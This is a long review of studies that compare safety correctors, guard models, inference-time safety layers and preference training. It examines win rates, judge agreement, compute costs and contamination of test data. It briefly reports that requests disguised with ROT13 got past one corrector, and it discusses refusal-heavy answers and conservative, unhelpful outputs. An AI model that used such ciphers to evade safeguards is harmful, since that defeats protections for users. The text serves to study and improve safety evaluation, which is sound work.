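The 11 models include Beaver-7B, which is related to Alpaca-7B but was trained with a form of RLHF designed for safety. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the corrector does by itself and what it adds to a model that has already had this training.

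| Model before correction | Harmlessness gain, BeaverTails | Harmlessness gain, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +47.0% | +70.7% |
| Beaver-7B | +12.0% | +6.0% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +2.4% | +4.1% |

The corrector adds much less to a model that already has safety training, as the filter in *WildGuard* did. It may be no worse at correcting Beaver's answers, because if fewer of them are harmful to begin with, more comparisons will end in ties whatever the corrector does. Beaver is also not the RLHF model from the head-to-head comparison, so these results can't fill in the conditions missing from that experiment.

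GPT-4 does not fit the pattern, because its answers gained 25.8% and 28.0% in harmlessness despite its extensive preference training. Ji and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often refused outright and that the corrector added information and warnings. In one of their examples, GPT-4 declines in a single sentence to recommend brothels in Tokyo, and the corrector turns this into a paragraph about illegality, consent and other ways to meet people. A judge might prefer the paragraph, but the original refusal contained nothing harmful to remove. A net win rate for harmlessness therefore doesn't measure a fall in the attack success rate.

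### What the experiment did not hold equal

Alpaca-7B and a corrector of the same size together use 14 billion parameters to answer a question, twice as many as Alpaca-7B tuned with RLHF or DPO. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter correctors are also built on Llama 2, which is newer than the model Alpaca is built on. A useful control would be to train Llama 2 on the questions and corrected answers and have it answer without seeing Alpaca's draft. If it did as well as Alpaca with a corrector, the gain would come from the newer model and the data, not from correction.

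Results for correctors of different sizes give a partial answer. The average harmlessness gain over the two safety sets was 21.6% with a 2-billion-parameter corrector, 23.8% with 7 billion and 26.0% with 13 billion. On dialogue summaries the gain rose from 36.4% to 55.2% and then 59.8%. Making an answer safer seems to require little ability beyond what the corrections teach, while improving a summary depends more on the corrector's own competence. (The smallest corrector was built on a different network, Gemma, so size is not the only difference.)

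The team also trained Alpaca-7B to imitate the corrector's output. Averaged over the two safety sets, this raised harmlessness by a net 63.7% over the original Alpaca, compared with 58.9% when the corrector itself rewrote the answers. Helpfulness rose by 14.0%, compared with 36.6% with the corrector. Ordinary training could therefore give the model the whole safety benefit, but only part of the gain in helpfulness. This is further evidence that safety depended more on the corrections themselves than on whether the team applied them to the model's answers or used them in training.

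RLHF and DPO on the same output produced similar safety gains, but helpfulness fell below the original Alpaca's by 38.9% and 51.3%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to conservative answers with little information. If the preference-trained models in the head-to-head comparison had the same problem, the corrector's large helpfulness margins are partly due to those models' weak answers. We should expect some loss of helpfulness when a model learns to refuse harmful requests, so the figures do not prove that the training was faulty.

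Tuning may have worsened the baselines' results. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.00002 for the corrector and 0.000001 for both SFT and DPO. Low rates are common for DPO, but SFT is the same kind of training as the corrector's and should also have been tried at the higher rate. The paper also lists only one value for DPO's β and one for the KL penalty in RLHF. The results therefore show each preference-trained model at a single setting, and a better setting might have reduced its losses.

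GPT-4 wrote more than half of the corrections and was also the first to judge the answers, so it may have favoured text in its own style. This should matter less in the first row of the head-to-head, where all the methods learned from the same corrections, than in the results for 11 models, where only one side had learned from GPT-4. Overlap between training and test prompts also favours the corrector most when its opponent was not trained on the data.

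### The human checks

Ji and colleagues respond to doubts about the judge by adding human review. In their main procedure, GPT-4 gave a verdict with its reasons, annotators reviewed it, and quality inspectors checked samples of 100 to 500 items. The inspectors agreed with the research team 85% of the time and with the annotators 82% of the time, and the annotators agreed with the team 80% of the time. These rates measure agreement between people after GPT-4 had given its verdict, so they do not show how often people would have reached that verdict on their own.

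The other check is more convincing. People compared original and corrected answers in a double-blind test, and the team compared their judgments with GPT-4's for four models on three measures. For the harmlessness of Alpaca-7B, the 2-billion-parameter corrector produced a gain of 65.3% by GPT-4's judgments and 62.2% by people's. None of the twelve pairs of results differed by more than 3.8 points. Averages can match even when people and GPT-4 disagree about individual answers, and the test did not include the models tuned by RLHF or DPO. Still, the gains over uncorrected answers are unlikely to be an artifact of using GPT-4 as the judge.

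The team also checked whether longer answers explained the corrector's gains, since judges tend to favour them. Corrected answers were shorter than the originals for seven of the 11 models, and for Alpaca-7B the average length hardly changed. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length, from 26 to 90 on the paper's measure, and also had the largest helpfulness gains on both safety sets. Length could explain some of Claude 2's improvement but very little of Alpaca-7B's.

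### Cheap to train, dearer to run

According to Ji and colleagues, tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 1.125 times the resources of training a corrector of the same size, and RLHF takes 2.25 times. For a 70-billion-parameter model the ratios are 11.25 and 22.5, because the corrector can stay at 7 billion parameters. One corrector can also serve many models, including commercial ones whose weights are secret.

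These ratios exclude the compute used to answer. Tuning doesn't change how much compute a model needs to run, but a corrector has to read every draft and write the answer again, even when it changes nothing. If the two networks are the same size, this roughly doubles the compute, and the user has to wait for both.

A rough estimate shows how many answers the corrector can process before it uses up the computation saved in training. Three passes through 50,000 triples make 150,000 training examples, and training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running the model over it. Correcting 450,000 answers therefore takes as much computation as training the corrector. If the paper's ratios hold for computation, the corrector's saving over DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model disappears after about 56,000 answers, while its saving over RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model lasts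 for almost ten million. A corrector can use less computation overall for a large model with modest traffic, but a busy service would soon use up the saving.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a corrector adds overhead at inference, but they call it tolerable and suggest correctors with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They also argue that a small model with a corrector can replace a larger model. Llama2-7B-Chat plus a corrector outperformed Llama2-13B-Chat in their closest comparison by inference compute, with 14 billion parameters against 13 billion. Llama2-13B-Chat plus a corrector did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat but had far fewer parameters.

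### Self-critique and later correctors

A model can also use the extra computation to revise its own answer, without the help of a second network. Ji and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model criticises its answer and then improves it. The other uses revision prompts from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model follows written principles. The corrector came first in six of eight comparisons, which covered the helpfulness and harmlessness of four models. The exceptions were the helpfulness of GPT-4, where self-critique gained 26.6% and the corrector 17.5%, and the harmlessness of Llama2-13B-Chat, where the revision prompts gained 27.4% and the corrector 19.5%. Self-critique made Beaver-7B's answers more harmful, by a net 11.6%. A separate corrector seems most useful for a model that is too weak to find its own mistakes.

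The corrector also beat best-of-n selection on average across eight open models, with either five or ten drafts. Its harmlessness margin on BeaverTails was 13.1% against the best of five and 14.5% against the best of ten. With a reliable scorer, more drafts should have narrowed the margin, so this comparison probably understates how well best-of-n selection can perform.

Other researchers have reported gains from the same general idea. *Aligners* (2024) describes a "squad" of correctors trained entirely on synthetic data, with separate classifiers, called inspectors, that guide which correctors to use. It reports consistent improvements for various models, including some that already had chat training. These results support correction as a method, but they can't confirm the Peking team's margins over RLHF and DPO because the correctors and data were different.

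*Stream Aligner* (2025) modifies the original design by correcting one sentence at a time. The corrector copies or rewrites each sentence, and the original model continues from the result. An early mistake is then less likely to spoil the rest of the draft. The method also depends less on the corrector's ability, because the original model contributes more to the answer.

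## Controlled experiments across several base models

The Peking University team compared its corrector with RLHF and DPO on only one base model, Alpaca-7B. The result might have differed on another base, since the same corrector raised harmlessness on HarmfulQA by a net 70.7% for Alpaca and only 4.1% for Llama2-70B-Chat. Experiments that repeat a comparison on several base models show which findings hold across them.

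### How different the starting points are

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) measured how often four open models give harmful answers to the prompts in four safety datasets. All four models are instruction-tuned and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two guard models scored the answers, and the rates are averages over the datasets.

| Model | Harmful answers, scored by WildGuard | Harmful answers, scored by Llama Guard 3 |
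|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.56% |
| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 2.70% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 12.87% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 23.60% |

Mistral's rate of harmful answers, as scored by WildGuard, is 62 times OLMo 2's. A filter that stopped 90% of harmful answers from any model would remove about 34 per hundred prompts from Mistral and about one per two hundred from OLMo 2. A study using Mistral would report a large effect, while one using OLMo 2 would need thousands of prompts to detect any, even though the filter was equally effective on both.

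Preference training does not explain how the four models rank on safety. The OLMo 2 checkpoint was the safest, although it came from the supervised stage, before any preference training. Researchers who used this checkpoint as the untreated model and Llama 3 as the preference-trained one would conclude that preference training makes harmful answers six times as common.

The models' ranking also depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5 gave fewer harmful answers than Llama 3 on BeaverTails (0.86% against 1.39%), but about four times as many on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests (41.54% against 10.50%).

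The same treatment can even help one model family and harm another. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on everyday tasks such as school mathematics, with and without 10% of the examples coming from Aegis, a publicly available safety dataset. Adding Aegis cut the average rate of harmful answers from 6.28% to 3.62% for Llama 3 and from 45.54% to 12.81% for Mistral, but raised it from 0.95% to 2.53% for OLMo 2. A model presumably benefits less from outside data when its own refusals are already more reliable than those in the data. The study used supervised training, but preference data could have the same problem.

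### The IBM comparison

Azmat and colleagues at IBM Research used three pretrained base models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B. Each model answered prompts from six datasets, and five other models then rewrote the answers.

Three of the five models were built specifically to correct answers. The w2s-aligner comes from the Peking team's *Aligner* project and the ethical-aligner from *Aligners*, and both have 7 billion parameters. The IBM team made the third, granite-aligner, by tuning a Granite model with 2 billion parameters. It rewrites an answer only after classifying it as harmful. The other two were ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, prompted to rewrite answers.

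Two panels of three judges each compared the rewritten answers with the originals and decided by majority. The first panel's judges were large language models, which were asked to pick the answer that was free of harmful content. The second panel's were reward models, which picked the answer they scored higher. The win rate here is the share of comparisons that the rewritten answer won, not the net win rate used for *Aligner*. Each entry below gives the first panel's win rate, then the second's, both averaged over the three base models.

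| Corrector | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner | 99.59% / 98.66% | 98.52% / 96.48% | 99.48% / 94.91% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98.47% / 93.86% | 97.71% / 91.51% | 95.20% / 75.30% |
| w2s-aligner | 95.02% / 92.86% | 91.05% / 89.93% | 88.97% / 79.41% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 93.04% / 92.08% | 89.80% / 88.08% | 94.35% / 86.33% |
| ethical-aligner | 63.28% / 48.39% | 50.99% / 39.37% | 33.20% / 16.67% |

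The choice of base hardly affects the top and bottom of this ranking. Across 36 comparisons (three bases, six datasets and two panels), the granite-aligner came first in 35 and the ethical-aligner came last in all 36. With the first panel on BeaverTails, changing the base moved each corrector's win rate by less than two points, while changing the corrector moved it by up to 36 points.

That stability is less reassuring than it looks, because a raw pretrained model is a very weak baseline. The team gave the base models no instructions beyond their own system prompts, so almost any competent rewrite will beat the draft, whichever base model produced it.

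### What the win rates leave out

The study compared each corrector only with the untreated base model. Suppose one corrector replaces each bad answer with a one-line refusal and another replaces it with a safe and useful explanation. Both would beat the base every time and score 100%, although most people would prefer the second. When four of five methods score around 90% or more, the test can barely distinguish them.

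The win rates also don't compare correction with preference training. Llama 3 8B Instruct had been through preference training, but in this part of the study it corrected another model's drafts. Its 98.47% win rate on BeaverTails measures how well it did that, and a model that corrects harmful answers well may still write them itself.

The granite-aligner has a further advantage because it changes only the answers it flags, which leaves nothing to compare for the rest. The published figures suggest that the team left those unflagged answers out. On TruthfulQA, the second panel's nine win rates for w2s-aligner, ethical-aligner and Mistral all correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 790, but none of granite-aligner's three do. If its win rates cover only flagged answers, they come from the drafts that were easiest to improve, while the other models were also judged on drafts that were already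 acceptable.

TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, but the 99.48% win rate on it is weak evidence of better factual accuracy, because the first panel judged answers on harm, defined to include injury, financial loss and neglect. A false answer about the capital of a country could easily win. The second panel's reward models score general preference, which may take some account of accuracy, but they did not check answers against the dataset's reference answers either. With that panel, Llama's win rate on TruthfulQA fell by 20 points.

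### Why near-unanimous judges can have an agreement score of zero

The judges' agreement looks alarmingly low. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, was 0.28 for the first panel and 0.43 for the second. It is defined as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed rate of disagreement between pairs of judges and D_e is the rate expected if the same verdicts fell on the items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

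Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers. Each favours the correction on 98 pairs, and their exceptions are on different pairs, so they disagree on four pairs and agree on 96%. Because 196 of their 200 verdicts favour the correction, randomly reassigning the verdicts would produce disagreement on an average of only 3.94% of pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4.00/3.94, or about −0.02. If each judge had split the verdicts evenly and they had still disagreed on only four pairs, the expected disagreement would have been about 50% and alpha 0.92.

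In the IBM study, granite-aligner's corrections of Llama's answers to TruthfulQA won 100% of the first panel's majority votes, but agreement between the judges had an alpha of −0.01. Azmat and colleagues noticed that agreement was lower where win rates were higher. They concluded that judges agree more often when the answers that need correcting contain some harm.

The arithmetic of alpha explains the pattern without reference to harm. This explanation can be tested against the other one, because it implies that alpha should also fall when the correction nearly always loses. With the reward models on TruthfulQA, the ethical-aligner won 12%, 15% and 23% of comparisons on the three bases, and alpha was 0.18, 0.26 and 0.35, respectively. On BeaverTails, where it won almost half, alpha was 0.38 on every base. As predicted, agreement was highest near an even split, not at the lowest win rates.

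The judges still often disagreed when comparisons were close. In the first panel's most evenly split comparisons, alpha was about 0.33 to 0.45, which corresponds to two judges agreeing on roughly 70% of items when guessing would give 50%. A study with lopsided results should report raw agreement as well as alpha, since either figure alone can mislead.

### Detection, speed and memory

Azmat and colleagues also tested whether each model could recognise a harmful answer. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the model flags).

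| Model | F1, BeaverTails | F1, XSTest responses |
|---|---|---|
| w2s-aligner | 0.817 | 0.609 |
| Granite 3.3 8B Instruct | 0.799 | 0.851 |
| granite-aligner | 0.774 | 0.841 |
| ethical-aligner | 0.725 | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.725 | 0.436 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.371 | 0.351 |

About 57% of the BeaverTails answers are harmful, so a program that flagged every answer would get an F1 of about 0.73. The ethical-aligner did no better. It altered nearly every answer, including harmless ones, which may also be why its win rates were so low. On XSTest, where harmful answers are a minority, altering so many harmless answers left it with an F1 of 0.297.

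Instruction tuning had opposite effects in different model families. On BeaverTails, it raised the share of correct verdicts from 62% to 72% for Llama and from 67% to 79% for Granite, but lowered it from 59% to 55% for Mistral. Mistral Instruct flagged only 23% of harmful answers. It ranked answers by harmfulness fairly well, with an AUC of 0.809 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the problem was mainly that it said yes too rarely. A lower threshold for flagging answers might have made it a decent detector.

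The team timed batches of 16 prompts on one A100 GPU. The granite-aligner took 11 to 14 seconds and used 13 GB of memory, while the other four took 18 to 27 seconds and used 32 to 39 GB. Those four have 7 or 8 billion parameters and granite-aligner has 2 billion, so the differences mostly reflect model size.

These figures appear to cover only the corrector, although the paper defines latency as the time from the user's input to the full output. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB at the usual 16-bit precision, so they could not fit within the 13 GB. Someone choosing between a corrected base model and an instruction-tuned model would have to add the time the base model takes to write its draft.

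### A safety test that reverses the ranking

The same study also uses StrongREJECT, which does not rely on comparisons with the base model. It scores answers to 313 forbidden requests from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (maximally harmful). The scores below are for requests without jailbreaks.

| System | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated base | 0.305 | 0.390 | 0.446 |
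| Base with w2s-aligner | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| Base with ethical-aligner | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.057 |
| Base with granite-aligner | 0.113 | 0.142 | 0.212 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.020 | 0.665 | 0.025 |

The granite-aligner ranked first in 35 of the 36 earlier comparisons but is now the weakest corrector on all three bases, probably because of its detector. StrongREJECT scores every answer, including harmful ones that granite-aligner failed to flag and passed on unchanged. When the team disguised requests with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, granite-aligner left the scores of all three bases unchanged. The ethical-aligner cut them by about 90%. It rewrites almost everything, which is an advantage in a test with no harmless requests.

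The last row appears to show instruction-tuned models answering on their own, so it is the study's closest comparison of training and correction. The result depends on the model family. The tuned Llama and Granite models were safer than their base models paired with any corrector. The tuned Mistral was far more harmful than its base model, and about 25 times as harmful as that base model paired with w2s-aligner. The average across families is 0.24 for instruction tuning and 0.05 for w2s-aligner, which makes correction seem much better even though it did worse in two of the three families.

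Mistral's poor score fits Fang and colleagues' finding that a Mistral model was the least safe of their four. Yet the same Mistral Instruct improved 93% of BeaverTails answers when its task was to correct them, so the win rates could not substitute for this test. Part of the gap between the two Mistral models may reflect competence, since tuning can make a model's answers more useful to a criminal. The last row also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because it includes whatever supervised tuning each developer did.

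The team also put four worked examples in the prompts of the untreated bases. Averaging the scores for the six categories of harm gives 0.016 for Llama, 0.045 for Mistral and 0.033 for Granite. The paper gives overall figures of 0.004 for Llama and 0.094 for Mistral, but each repeats the score for a single category. The examples therefore made Llama and Granite safer than any of the three correctors did, without changing any weights or running a second model. The team did not measure whether the prompts also caused needless refusals.

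### InferenceGuard on two related models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a crossed design. It tests an external layer, InferenceGuard, on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-v3-7B, a related model with preference training for safety.

InferenceGuard steers an answer while the model is writing it. The model generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and InferenceGuard keeps the best quarter and repeats the process. Each answer starts with a safety budget of 10 points. A separate model deducts points for harmful text as it appears, and InferenceGuard heavily penalises any continuation that uses up the budget. In the fuller version, a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters uses the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will finish within budget.

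The rival methods, such as best-of-n and beam search, originally optimized only for reward. To make the comparison with a safety method meaningful, the team added a safety penalty to each, weighting safety cost five times as heavily as task cost. The team also built stronger versions of best-of-n and beam search that use InferenceGuard's safety budget. Each entry below gives the share of answers within budget, the average reward and the time per answer.

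| Model | No layer | Beam search with safety budget | InferenceGuard with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.5%, 6.15, 1.1 s | 58.9%, 8.29, 39 s | 91.0%, 6.81, 71 s |
| Beaver-v3-7B | 75.9%, 5.83, 1.2 s | 97.4%, 10.31, 39 s | 100%, 10.27, 39 s |

The outer columns can be read as a crossed design. Alpaca with the layer alone was safer (91.0%) than Beaver with preference training alone (75.9%). By this measure, each treatment helped even when the other was present, with the layer adding 24 points to the trained model and training adding 9 points to the model with the layer.

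InferenceGuard beats the strengthened baseline, beam search with the same budget, by 32 points on Alpaca but by less than 3 on Beaver, where beam search took the same time and earned a marginally higher reward. A team that tested only Beaver, the trained model, would have found little use for the critic. With the simpler penalty, beam search reached only 87.4% on Beaver, so most of InferenceGuard's apparent advantage over that version came from the budget.

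There are two serious reservations about these results. First, the same cost model both steers and scores the answers, which favours the layer over Beaver's training because only the layer uses that model for every answer. Second, the layer took about 65 times as long as Alpaca alone and 33 times as long as Beaver alone, and a busy service could rarely accept such a delay.

The "almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem that answers stay within budget with probability one if a solution of finite cost exists and the system finds the optimal one. The experiment uses only an approximate search, and 9% of Alpaca's answers exceeded the budget. Answers that stay within budget can also be unusable. Another method, ARGS, kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within budget when guided by the cost model, but their average reward was 0.01, and the paper's sample outputs from ARGS are mostly garbled.

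### The base model inside the corrector

A gain from external correction may come from the network the corrector is built on rather than its correction training. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*. They trained correctors for six kinds of harm, including violence, profanity and social bias, as small sets of extra weights attached to Granite 3.3 models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. A trained router picks the corrector for each answer. For comparison, they asked instruction-tuned models without correction training to repair the same answers. According to two judge models, the ordinary Granite models performed about as well as the trained correctors.

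The simplest explanation is that Granite could already remove harm from an answer and needed only the instruction to do so. Without this control, a reader would have credited the correction training with the whole gain over the uncorrected answers. The judges considered only harm, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss other qualities such as relevance, so training may have had benefits that the test did not measure.

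Training improved routing. The trained routers identified the type of harm with F1 scores above 80%, and even the 2-billion-parameter version outperformed most of the larger models that relied on a prompt. However, the labels came from Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, so these scores measure how well the routers reproduce its labels.

This design also ties the corrector to its base model. The added weights can reuse the base model's earlier computation on the conversation, so the delay before a correction stays roughly constant as the conversation grows. The corrector loses this advantage if it has to repair another model's answers.

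Guard models vary even more. *TRACE* reports F1 scores on final answers from 34.69% to 86.11% for 18 guards. Family mattered more than size. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 81.52%, while LlamaGuard-4, with 12 billion, scored 62.92%. Some of this gap could reflect a bias toward Qwen guards, because Qwen models wrote some of the test answers and one of the three annotators was a Qwen model.

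The two guards that Fang and colleagues used as scorers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, reached 69.86% and 65.95% in the same test. These scores help explain how the two could differ by 14 points on Mistral's average rate of harmful answers. Both put the four families in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. Any study that adds a guard to a model should name the guard's base and size, and ideally repeat the test with a guard from a different family.

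### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Researchers usually tune a proposed method for weeks but run the methods they compare it with at default settings. Giving every method the same settings can also be unfair, because those settings may suit only one of them.

In *GR-SAP*, a recent example, Fang and colleagues propose protecting a model's safety during fine-tuning by mixing in safety examples generated by the model itself. They varied the share of these examples, found that 10% worked well, and used 10% for the rival datasets too. In one test, raising the share of their own examples from 10% to 30% increased Llama 3's harmful answers from 0.86% to 8.07%. If Aegis, one of the rival datasets, works best at a different share, the comparison understates how well it protects safety. In the main result for Llama 3, the model gave 0.58% harmful answers with their method and 3.62% with Aegis.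 Their method may well remain ahead after better tuning, but the experiment does not establish by how much.

The InferenceGuard study has the same weakness in its shared safety penalty. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues checked one alternative, doubling the penalty's weight for best-of-500 on Alpaca. This raised the safety rate only from 52.2% to 54.0% and reduced the reward from 6.04 to 5.51. The result suggests that poor tuning was not the main reason best-of-n fell so far behind there, though it is not evidence about the other methods. A few such checks take little effort and make a large margin much more believable.

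### Choosing base models for a new comparison

A new study should cover several model families with different rates of harmful answers before treatment. Several sizes from one family are a poor substitute, because they tend to share training data and methods. Agreement among only three families is weak evidence that one treatment is better. If neither treatment were better and each family's result were a coin toss, all three would still agree one time in four. With five families, the chance falls to one in sixteen. Adding prompts doesn't lower this chance, since it only makes each family's result more precise. The study should report each family's results separately, because an average can hide a reversal like Mistral's.

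Each model family also needs a published checkpoint from after supervised tuning but before preference training. If a developer releases only a raw model and a finished assistant, the difference between them combines the effects of both stages. With the intermediate checkpoint, researchers can apply preference training to one copy and attach the external layer to another. OLMo 2 offers such a checkpoint. Of the four families that Fang and colleagues tested, it is the only one with a published training corpus, so researchers can check whether the base model has already seen the test questions.

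Researchers should then tune each method separately on each base model, using held-out prompts and trying the same number of settings. They should put the same effort into the untreated base model, because four worked examples helped so much in the IBM study.

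## Audits of test data: contamination and overlap with training sets

Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants of them, appear in the data a system learned from. A model trained on a test question may answer it from memory, and a guard model trained on a prompt with its label may repeat the label. This can distort a comparison of preference training with external correction if one side's training data includes more of the test than the other's.

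### How test items reach a system

The base model's pretraining data may include benchmark questions, since many web pages reproduce popular ones. The preference data may contain test prompts along with judgments of which answers are better. The data used to train a guard or corrector may also contain test prompts, and so may the separate pretraining data of the network it is built on.

If both arms of a comparison start from the same base model, contamination from pretraining text is largely balanced, because both arms start with whatever the base model memorized. A shared base does not balance contamination from test prompts in the preference data, which only the preference-trained model was trained on, or in the guard's training data, which only the guard was trained on.

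The effect of contamination also depends on the type of test. A system can memorise the answer to a factual question. A harmful prompt has no single right answer, but a system can learn to refuse that prompt or one very like it.

### Training can bring out what the base memorised

Even contamination in a shared base model may help one arm more than the other. In the best-known example, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a public set of 500 math problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards still raised it by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

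Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attributed such gains to contamination. They gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen reproduced none of the questions in a test set published after its release. The team also generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

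Shao and colleagues argued instead that random rewards made the model write its reasoning as computer code more often, which was already associated with better answers. Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one the model learned no new mathematics from the reward.

If researchers train one copy of this Qwen model and attach a fact-checker to another, both copies will have memorized the same MATH-500 problems, but the trained copy could gain 20 points that would disappear on new problems. Selection could produce a similar gain, because a scorer may pick the one draft in eight that contains the memorized answer. A filter that only blocks answers could not produce such a gain. The effect may be smaller on safety tests, since a refusal does not depend on a particular memorized answer.

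### One family of safety datasets

Safety datasets often include prompts from one another. Anthropic's human preference dataset, HH-RLHF, includes prompts from exercises in which people tried to draw out harmful answers. Some of the prompts in BeaverTails come from those exercises, according to Azmat and colleagues, and PKU-SafeRLHF in turn includes prompts from BeaverTails.

Ji and colleagues drew training questions for their corrector from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and other sources, then tested it on BeaverTails, so the documented link between the training and test questions is a shared origin. They removed duplicate training questions, but in describing the dataset they don't mention comparing it with the test prompts, so the number of prompts that appear in both sets could be zero or substantial. Even with no exact copies, the training questions probably resemble the test prompts in topic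 and phrasing.

The corrector's training data also included output from eight of the 11 models it was tested on. Six had written draft answers, and GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat had written corrections. Averaged over the two safety sets, the 7-billion-parameter corrector's net gain in harmlessness was 29.7% for the six models that wrote drafts and 17.8% for the three that contributed nothing (GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B). The overlap may not explain the difference, because the six include Alpaca and the Vicuna models, whose answers left more to correct. But the results for those three models are better evidence of how the corrector would perform on a model whose output it was not trained on.

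Azmat and colleagues describe the benchmarks in their IBM comparison as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data that the tested systems learned from. That is doubtful for the Peking team's w2s-aligner, because two of the benchmarks, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF (a subset of PKU-SafeRLHF), belong to the same family as its training data. However, this relationship does not reliably predict its performance. In the detection test, it had the highest F1 on BeaverTails but only the fifth highest on SafeRLHF.

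### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for runs of words (n-grams) from the test. Researchers remove punctuation and convert the text to lowercase, list every run of, say, 13 words in each test item, and flag the item if any run also appears in the training data. This requires access to the training data, which few developers publish.

Checking for shared runs of 13 words suits long passages better than short safety prompts. "Can I mix bleach and ammonia to kill wasps?" has only nine words, so it contains no such run. Checking for runs of four words would catch an exact copy, but it would also flag unrelated questions that share a common phrase, and it would still miss "Will ammonia and bleach together get rid of wasps?" In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues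 (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions that passed the usual overlap checks, and its scores rose to about the level of GPT-4's.

If the training data is secret, researchers can try a membership test. A model should assign higher probability to questions it was trained on, so researchers compute the average log-probability of a question's words and compare it with the average for similar questions that cannot have been in the training data. They classify the question as training data if it scores above some threshold. One refinement uses only the least probable words, because a new text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability.

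Membership inference attacks try to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried them on large models whose training text is public and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. Some earlier successes occurred because the "seen" texts were older than the "unseen" ones, so the tests were picking up differences between the two periods.

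A membership test that does somewhat better than chance can still mislead. Suppose a model was trained on 100 of 1,000 test prompts, and the test flags 20% of those prompts and 10% of the others. It flags 20 prompts correctly and 90 wrongly, so 82% of the prompts it flags are not contaminated. Removing the flagged prompts would leave 80 of the 100 contaminated ones.

Contamination from reinforcement learning is even harder to detect. The model trains on answers it writes itself, so training on a test question does not directly make the question's text more probable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing tests did little better than guessing on this kind of contamination. They instead prompt the model for an answer and then for a different line of reasoning. If the model's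 uncertainty follows nearly the same pattern both times, the model has probably settled into one line of reasoning during training. This method worked better than the older tests, but it can only estimate how likely it is that the model was exposed to the question.

The remaining option is to change the test by rewording old questions, altering the numbers in them or writing new ones after the model's release. If the new test is as hard as the old one and follows the same labelling rules, a lower score suggests that the model relied on familiarity with the old questions. Two recent studies of guard models show how much these conditions matter.

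### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) reports a test of ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Each guard judged each prompt once. Accuracy was the share of correct verdicts, counting both harmful prompts flagged and harmless ones allowed. The results for six of the guards follow.

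| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, so chance cannot explain Qwen3Guard's fall. Young suggests overfitting to public benchmarks or contamination as possible causes, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination.

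Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that flagged everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, while a lenient guard would score much lower on the new set even if it had memorised nothing. LlamaGuard-3-8B allowed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. If those rates held on both sets, it would score 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, which accounts for nearly all of its fall.

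The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains only about three points of Qwen3Guard's drop. Calculated from the published totals, its detection rate on harmful prompts alone was about 90% on the public set and between 29% and 36% on the new one.

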